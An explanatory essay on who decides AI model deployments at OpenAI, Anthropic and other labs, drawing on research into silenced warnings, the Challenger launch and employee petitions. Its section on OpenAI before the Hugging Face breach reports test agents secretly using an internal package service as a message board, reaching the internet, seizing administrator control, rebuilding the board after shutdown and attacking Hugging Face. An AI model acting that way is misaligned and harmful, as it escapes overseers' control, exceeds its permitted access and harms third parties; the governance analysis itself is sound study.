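# Who should have a say in an AI lab's deployment decisions, and by what process

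## What is a deployment decision, and who makes it at the main AI labs?

A deployment decision determines whether people may use an AI model, and on what terms. Those people may be the lab's own staff, a selected group of outsiders or the general public. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models and offer them to others, face this decision whenever they finish a new model or think of a new use for an old one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are among the largest labs.

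A lab makes deployment decisions several times a year, usually under a safety framework it wrote itself. The framework lists the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, the protections those capabilities require, and who decides. Laws in California and the European Union now shape these frameworks, but the lab still makes the decision. The frameworks show who may stop a release, but not whether anyone has ever done so.

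### From internal use to general release

The earliest decision is whether staff may use a model inside the company. A capable model can do harm even if no customer can reach it, because it can write the lab's code and act on computer systems, whether the lab's own or other people's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

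Labs now treat internal use as a step with its own checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three separate stages. The company keeps models in sealed-off computer environments during research, tests and closely monitors them when staff begin to use them, and guards against misuse at scale once outsiders have access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers a review done before internal deployment.

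The next stage is limited release, to users the lab has chosen or vetted. The case for it is that these users will not use the model to cause serious harm, and that the lab can widen the group gradually while watching for abuse. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. Eadicicco (30 November 2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause does not by itself stop staff or selected customers from using the models.

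A lab may also have to decide whether to accept a particular customer or use, such as a contract with an army or a product that gives medical advice. The purpose is new in these cases, even if the model is a year old and its abilities are well understood. Under a rule that covers some of these decisions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety framework, reviews major contracts for consistency with that framework.

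A deployment decision can concern internal use or a change in the terms of use, as well as the launch of a new model. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework, applies to every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that the company plans to release externally. It also applies to agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, if they substantially extend what AI can do, even when only staff will use them. A significant change in the terms of use can bring an old model back for review. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is one such change, and it is a serious one because a lab cannot recall copied weights the way it can withdraw a service that runs on its own computers.

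### Questions of fact and questions of value

How much danger a model poses is a question of fact, though often a hard one. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is whether a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Specialists can investigate this by running trials, consulting biologists and debating the results, and people who have done that work are better placed to answer than people who have not.

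Whether a model should serve a particular purpose depends on which ends are worth serving and who should bear the risks. A virologist has no special standing on those questions. The staff who built the model, the directors who answer for the company's purpose and the people affected by the deployment all have some claim to be heard. If one group decides everything, it will decide some matters on which it knows no more than anyone else.

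In practice, deployment decisions combine the two questions, usually in a word like "sufficient". OpenAI's internal reviewers ask whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Testing can show how well a safeguard works, but it can't settle how much remaining risk is tolerable, or in exchange for what. OpenAI partly separates the two questions by having a group of reviewers assess the remaining risk and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accept it. Anthropic requires both to be addressed in one document, where the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has found.

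Even the factual half requires a good deal of judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since redefined the threshold. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier pace, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, in which it found that the model alone did not meet the threshold but called this finding uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out,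 because the answer depends on whether the question is about one model or the whole company.

Decision-makers may also follow every rule and still make the wrong decision if they are given too low an estimate of a model's danger, because that estimate affects which protections apply. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, although this requires roughly 20% more computing.

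Many questions of value never enter these processes, because the labs define the relevant harms narrowly. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The legal document covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Concerns about surveillance, or about a chatbot's effects on lonely users, therefore have a much less clear route to the person who decides.

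### Ways to object, and ways to be wrong

People can influence a deployment decision to very different degrees. Advice is a view that the decision-maker may be required to hear but need not follow. A hold is the power to pause a release for a limited time while someone answers a specific question. A veto is the power to block a release until the holder agrees or a designated higher body lifts the veto. An override is a decision to go ahead despite an objection, made by someone with the authority to do so.

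Suppose a tester believes a model's protections are weak. What happens next depends on the lab's rules, even if the evidence is the same. If the tester can only advise, they can write a memo but can't stop the launch. With a hold, they can stop it for, say, two weeks while colleagues repeat an experiment. With a veto, they can stop it until they are satisfied or someone with the authority, such as the board, lifts the stop. If the chief executive has the right to launch anyway and uses it, that is an override.

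A lab can err by releasing something it should have stopped (a missed danger) or by blocking or delaying something that was safe to release (a needless stop). Stronger powers to object reduce missed dangers but tend to produce more needless stops, unless they also improve what the decision-maker knows. Needless stops are harder to see afterwards, because nobody can point to the benefits of a product that never came out.

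The labs' documents consider both the risk of missing a danger and the risk of needless caution. OpenAI asks its reviewers to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as they can while still reducing severe risks. But it also reports treating some models as past a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they were, accepting some needless caution in order to miss fewer dangers.

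Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, makes a more ambitious argument about stopping. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other labs did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, stopping can reduce safety as well as lose money. The argument has force, but it is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and it depends on a forecast of what rivals would do. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

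### OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges models. Before deployment, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and staff compile the results in a report on its capabilities. The SAG reads the report and decides what to recommend. It may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it may ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts.

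If the model has crossed a threshold, a further report describes the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose additional ones or different terms of release. All its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

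The SAG therefore only advises. OpenAI is unusually frank in saying that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". If the group asks for more evidence, leadership can proceed without waiting for it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since one accountable person decides and a committee cannot delay a launch by asking questions. But advisers may need to contradict the person who appoints them.

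The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, the SSC can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The SSC can also halt a release, although the framework does not mention this power. Because the people who hold these powers do not run the company day to day, their effectiveness depends heavily on whether the SSC hears of a problem before the launch. Employees may report suspected breaches and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information.

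OpenAI's framework requires one halt by rule instead of leaving it to a person's judgment. If a model has "Critical" capabilities, meaning ones that could open up an unprecedented kind of threat, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That rule came into play in 2026 with a model named Astra. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. It had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. In its statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the risks.

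Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using the existing framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In late September it was still working on rules for the stage before deployment, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains early guidelines for the evidence a lab should have to assemble before continuing a frontier training run.

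The legal document of May 2026 left these arrangements in place. OpenAI (2026) introduced it by saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the document refers to the framework for the details of deployment governance. It also adds oversight of these risks by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for the purposes of European law.

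### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together, based on a Risk Report. The company's experts write this report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and certain powerful models it uses internally. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The two then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. Since new models come out between reports, the officer is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

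The officer has a veto if both signatures are necessary. But Anthropic has no stated procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and in most companies an employee who disagrees with the chief executive loses. The officer's position is stronger on paper than that of OpenAI's SAG, which leadership can bypass outright, but the wording doesn't make clear how much stronger.

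The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders and elects a majority of the board, normally learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. But both must approve the Risk Report when a major reason for going ahead is the marginal-risk argument that the lab's model adds little danger because other labs' models already pose the same risk.

This is a sensible place to put a veto, because any lab can argue at any time that others are doing it anyway, and the people making that argument have an interest in believing it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out that under the reporting system Anthropic may state that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. The weak point is the trigger, because somebody has to judge whether the argument played a "major" role.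 Judgment calls on how to interpret the policy are among the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people whose decision the exception would send to a higher level.

OpenAI allows a similar argument, with different checks. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. It does not require additional board approval.

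Anthropic gives outsiders a more definite role than OpenAI does, though a narrow one. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Read literally, this requirement would not apply to the November 2026 announcement to investors, which rested on future models rather than one that had already crossed the threshold. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review on its own initiative, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may arrive after the decision, though Anthropic writes that it will try to move the review earlier.

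Anthropic routinely gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to everyone with regular clearance. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly account of these reports.

| | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, through the Risk Report |
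| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees the decision | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally told afterwards |
| Who else can stop or reverse it | The SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Board or Trust, if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
| Outside review | At the company's discretion | Compulsory in one narrow case, or when the Trust asks |

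These arrangements change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them created the Trust's powers over outside review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides, as with deployment decisions.

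### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability needs a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve. If the model has reached the dangerous level, the company can't release it generally until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. This gives that body something close to a veto, although its members are the company's own people.

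Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision based on a written recommendation. Meta's 2025 framework also reserves the judgment for senior decision-makers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI relied on "risk owners", people responsible for particular risks. All four companies may have changed their wording since.

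Outside comparisons can make these provisions look stronger than they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among nine elements that recur across the labs' frameworks, and defines it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. Under the definition used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, an advisory group that the chief executive can bypass would count as internal oversight, and so would a council that must approve a model before release, though only the council can block the release.

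## Why do warnings inside a company fail to reach the people who decide?

The power to stop a release is useful only if the person who holds it hears of the danger in time. Chief executives and board members seldom see a model misbehave firsthand. A tester or security engineer usually sees it first, and the warning then has to pass through colleagues, meetings and managers. It can get lost at any of those points, several of which researchers have studied closely.

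### Employees who say nothing

Some warnings fail because employees never voice them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), by the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, draws on interviews with 40 employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Of these employees, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment.

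Forty interviews can't show how common silence is across workplaces, but the reasons people gave for it are informative. Rules against retaliation address the fear of punishment, but they do much less for someone who expects to look foolish or who raised a concern last year and never got an answer.

### What only one person knows

Even if everyone is willing to talk, a group can miss what one member knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best on the full evidence, with eight good points against four for each of the others. Of the groups given all the evidence, 83% chose A.

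Stasser and Titus divided the evidence among the members of other groups. In one version, each member read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each person. Each member also read all four of candidate B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked better to each student, although the group together had enough information to see that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only 18% of the groups with divided evidence chose A.

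Groups are more likely to discuss a fact that everyone knows than one that only one member knows, partly because more people can bring it up. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to arrive with a preference and talk about the evidence that supports it, which is mostly evidence everyone has read.

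The result held up when Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had full information. Groups decided better when they discussed a larger share of the information that only one member had. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference, so moving a launch review into a shared document would probably not solve the problem by itself.

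Most of these experiments used students with little at stake and no boss present. But James Larson and colleagues (1996) found a similar pattern in 24 hospital teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student, who were diagnosing hypothetical patients. The teams discussed shared information more, and sooner, than information only one member had. The residents, who led the teams, asked more questions and repeated more of the unshared facts as the discussion went on, which suggests that a chair can help by seeking out what others know.

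### Real and staged disagreement

A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). One member of each group argued for an unpopular position, either out of conviction or because the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did. In a companion study the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who had listened to a devil's advocate mainly thought of more arguments for what they already believed.

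Assigning someone to argue against a plan still has some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Real disagreement seems to help more, even when the dissenter is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups a task in which members had to pool information they held separately to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members first favoured different wrong candidates chose the right one more often than groups whose members all favoured the same wrong one. A lab that wants a launch plan challenged would do better to find an engineer who doubts it than to assign someone to argue against it.

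### Challenger

Warnings can also fade because the problem they describe keeps happening. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged the safety margin sufficient and kept flying. Each time a later flight caused more damage, they compared it with what the shuttle had already survived.

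Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the staff followed the rules and held the required reviews, and each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it. She rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Her finding suggests that adding more reviews may not be enough.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, the forecast was for a freezing night in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F by launch time. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight more hot gas had leaked past a seal than ever before. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, knew that cold rubber hardens and closes gaps more slowly.

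That evening 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference between Thiokol and NASA. Boisjoly and Thompson presented their evidence, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch. The managers also had a fair technical point, because gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F too. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger.

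Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch. When Thiokol came back on the line with its new answer, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan records that one NASA engineer who sided with Boisjoly had told his own supervisor so but said nothing on the call. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

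NASA's reviews normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, later told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that they had been asked to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. Nobody could have proved that, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. When evidence is thin, the burden of proof largely determines the decision. The engineers' charts justified a delay under the usual rule, but they were too weak to stop the launch once the burden was reversed.

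The evidence linking O-ring damage to cold was stronger than anyone on the call realised. The engineers had looked for a link only among the flights with damage. The commission also included the flights without damage, and found that O-rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol had the records for all 24 flights, but nobody had compared them.

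Jesse Moore, who gave NASA's final approval, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, were not on the call and did not hear about it before the launch. NASA's booster managers thought they had resolved the matter at their own level. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts. NASA later created a formal procedure for taking a dissent up the hierarchy.

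### OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

Several groups of staff at OpenAI raised warnings over several months in 2026, and these never came to a head in a single meeting. That makes the failure harder to see and perhaps more typical.

The first reported warning reached OpenAI's top executives months before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails from two employees who worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures.

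OpenAI disputes the general picture. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same investigation, includes a reply from the spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. A company can have a working channel and still ignore a warning. These employees' warnings reached executives who had the authority to act on them but also had a schedule to keep.

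The account of what staff saw in the tests comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Its models were working as agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and, in many tests, off the internet. From 12 May, some of them began leaving notes for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. But the news did not reach enough people. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the wider implications "were not yet understood" when it dealt with a more serious problem in early July.

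On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They had correctly identified much of what was wrong, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

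OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without the responders' own account, any explanation is a guess. One plausible explanation is that an alert about hacking looks less alarming during a hacking test. Another, Vaughan's, is that the responders compared the alert with earlier oddities that had done no harm. There may have been such oddities, since Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

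The agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered.

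Yet one team had seen the message board about six weeks earlier, and other staff had identified it only eight days before the July response. This is close to a hidden profile, because different people in the company held different pieces of the information. The leaders saw a broken service with a security hole, so they closed the hole. If they had also known that agents had been seeking out each other and the internet since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way. The agents did, and by 8 July they had a new message board.

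It is also unclear who approved the restart, or why. Pressure to release on time may have been one reason, given what the executives had reportedly told the two employees. But the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the launch schedule cannot fully explain the decision.

The scale of what followed shows how little the company could see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face.

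OpenAI learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, but they did not yet know that the alert and the breach were connected. They made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. They had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

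No outsider has published a check of this account of who knew what. OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which concentrated on the agents' behavior from 7 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it. Not For Private Gain adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier failures.

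Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because after a disaster people look for the alerts that came before it and overlook the ones that led to nothing. OpenAI has not said how many similar alarms its responders investigated and rightly dismissed that spring. If there were hundreds, stopping the test each time would have caused hundreds of needless interruptions. The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse this way, because the responders had already established that the activity was real.

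### Changing what happens by default

OpenAI has since conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its new rules place the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers had expected. When a monitor raises one of the most severe kinds of alert, it pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In effect, this lets on-call staff put a hold on the activity. The rule would probably have required the responders of 27 June to stop the test, provided the system had ranked the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working out who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

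OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, the two employees had reportedly asked for monitoring during tests, which was the protection that was missing.

The 30-minute rule would not have helped them much, because it covers alarms about something a model is doing now, and they were objecting to how the company ran all its tests. No one gets paged about that kind of objection, and the executive who receives it can answer that the schedule comes first.

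Petitions, safety officers, boards, ethics councils and outside reviewers are all possible ways to get warnings through. The test for each is whether it brings out what one person knows, even if that person is junior, unsure or alone in the view, and gets that knowledge to someone who can act on it before the release. Boisjoly gave his warning on a 34-person call, but it did not reach the man who could have cancelled the launch, because he was not on the call.

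## What have employee petitions changed?

A lab can easily overrule one engineer who objects, but a letter signed by a thousand is harder to ignore, because some of them may resign and the letter will probably reach the newspapers. None of the labs' safety frameworks gives petitions any formal standing, so they are only advisory, and their influence depends on how much harm the signers could do to the company.

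Most well-known employee petitions at technology companies have been about who should be allowed to use a product, and very few have been about whether the product was safe.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage to help the military find targets. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms.

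This is still the clearest case of staff changing a company's decision about how to use its AI. But Google's contract was small, reportedly about $9 million, though managers had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The Pentagon also carried on with other suppliers, so the practice the signers objected to continued.

The pledge on weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it from its principles. By then staff were less able to object. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the reporter that Google had reacted to the revolt by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She also thought layoffs across the industry had reduced employees' influence.

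### Dragonfly, the army headset and Project Nimbus

In August 2018 Google employees learned from the press that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 of them signed a letter complaining that they didn't know enough to judge the ethics of their own work and asking for a formal role in ethics reviews. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

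It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because members of Congress, the US vice-president and human rights groups had also criticized Dragonfly, and Google's privacy staff had reportedly objected to how engineers were collecting data for it. The signers also asked for a lasting role in such decisions but didn't get one.

Microsoft's staff had less success in February 2019, when about 250 of them asked the company to cancel a contract, worth up to $479 million, to adapt its HoloLens headset for US soldiers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused within days, arguing that Microsoft should not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect them. Two years later the army agreed to a deal worth up to about $22 billion to produce the headsets. Microsoft handed the programme to another company, Anduril, in 2025 after soldiers had reported headaches and nausea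 in trials, but the petition had little to do with the handover.

Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, has drawn protests since 2021. That year, about 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees signed a letter against it, withholding their names because they feared retaliation. In April 2024, some Google employees occupied offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, according to the protesters, and kept the contract.

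Microsoft made a narrower concession over Israel in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Its staff had protested for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them. But Microsoft acted after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, which would have breached the company's terms of service. The protesters had kept attention on the issue, and the journalists supplied specific evidence that the company could check against those terms.

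### The military contracts of 2026

In April 2026, Google faced a question much like the one raised by Maven when it was negotiating to put Gemini, its main AI model, on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

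The signers made a practical argument as well as a moral one. They pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see how the military was using its models. As The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarises the argument, trust would be the only safeguard against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

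Google signed the contract anyway. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that it allows "any lawful government purpose" and does not let Google veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow it. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

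A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and that many colleagues had never heard of the deal because Google had not announced it internally. Indifference may also have kept the number down. Google's staff were evidently still willing to sign petitions, but far more signed one about their own jobs. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that in July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition signed by 4,500 Google workers for protection against layoffs.

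Some opponents of the deal left Google. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafting a framework for government contracts that he says the company never evaluated. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract.

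Liguori's resignation may have led DeepMind to reconsider its employment contracts, though the Pentagon deal remains in place. She published her own contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion about the clause. DeepMind is now considering amending existing contracts, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the union.

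OpenAI conceded more over its Pentagon contract earlier in the year. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but the company did not abandon the contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of the text. Because customers and employees were protesting at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the concession was due to the staff.

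### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A petition usually loses influence once the company has answered it. A union lasts longer and can make the employer negotiate, which is partly why it appeals to DeepMind's London staff. They began organising after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

In spring 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. Computer Weekly reported that 98% were in favour. Only existing CWU members voted, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that Google turned down the request in May and offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service.

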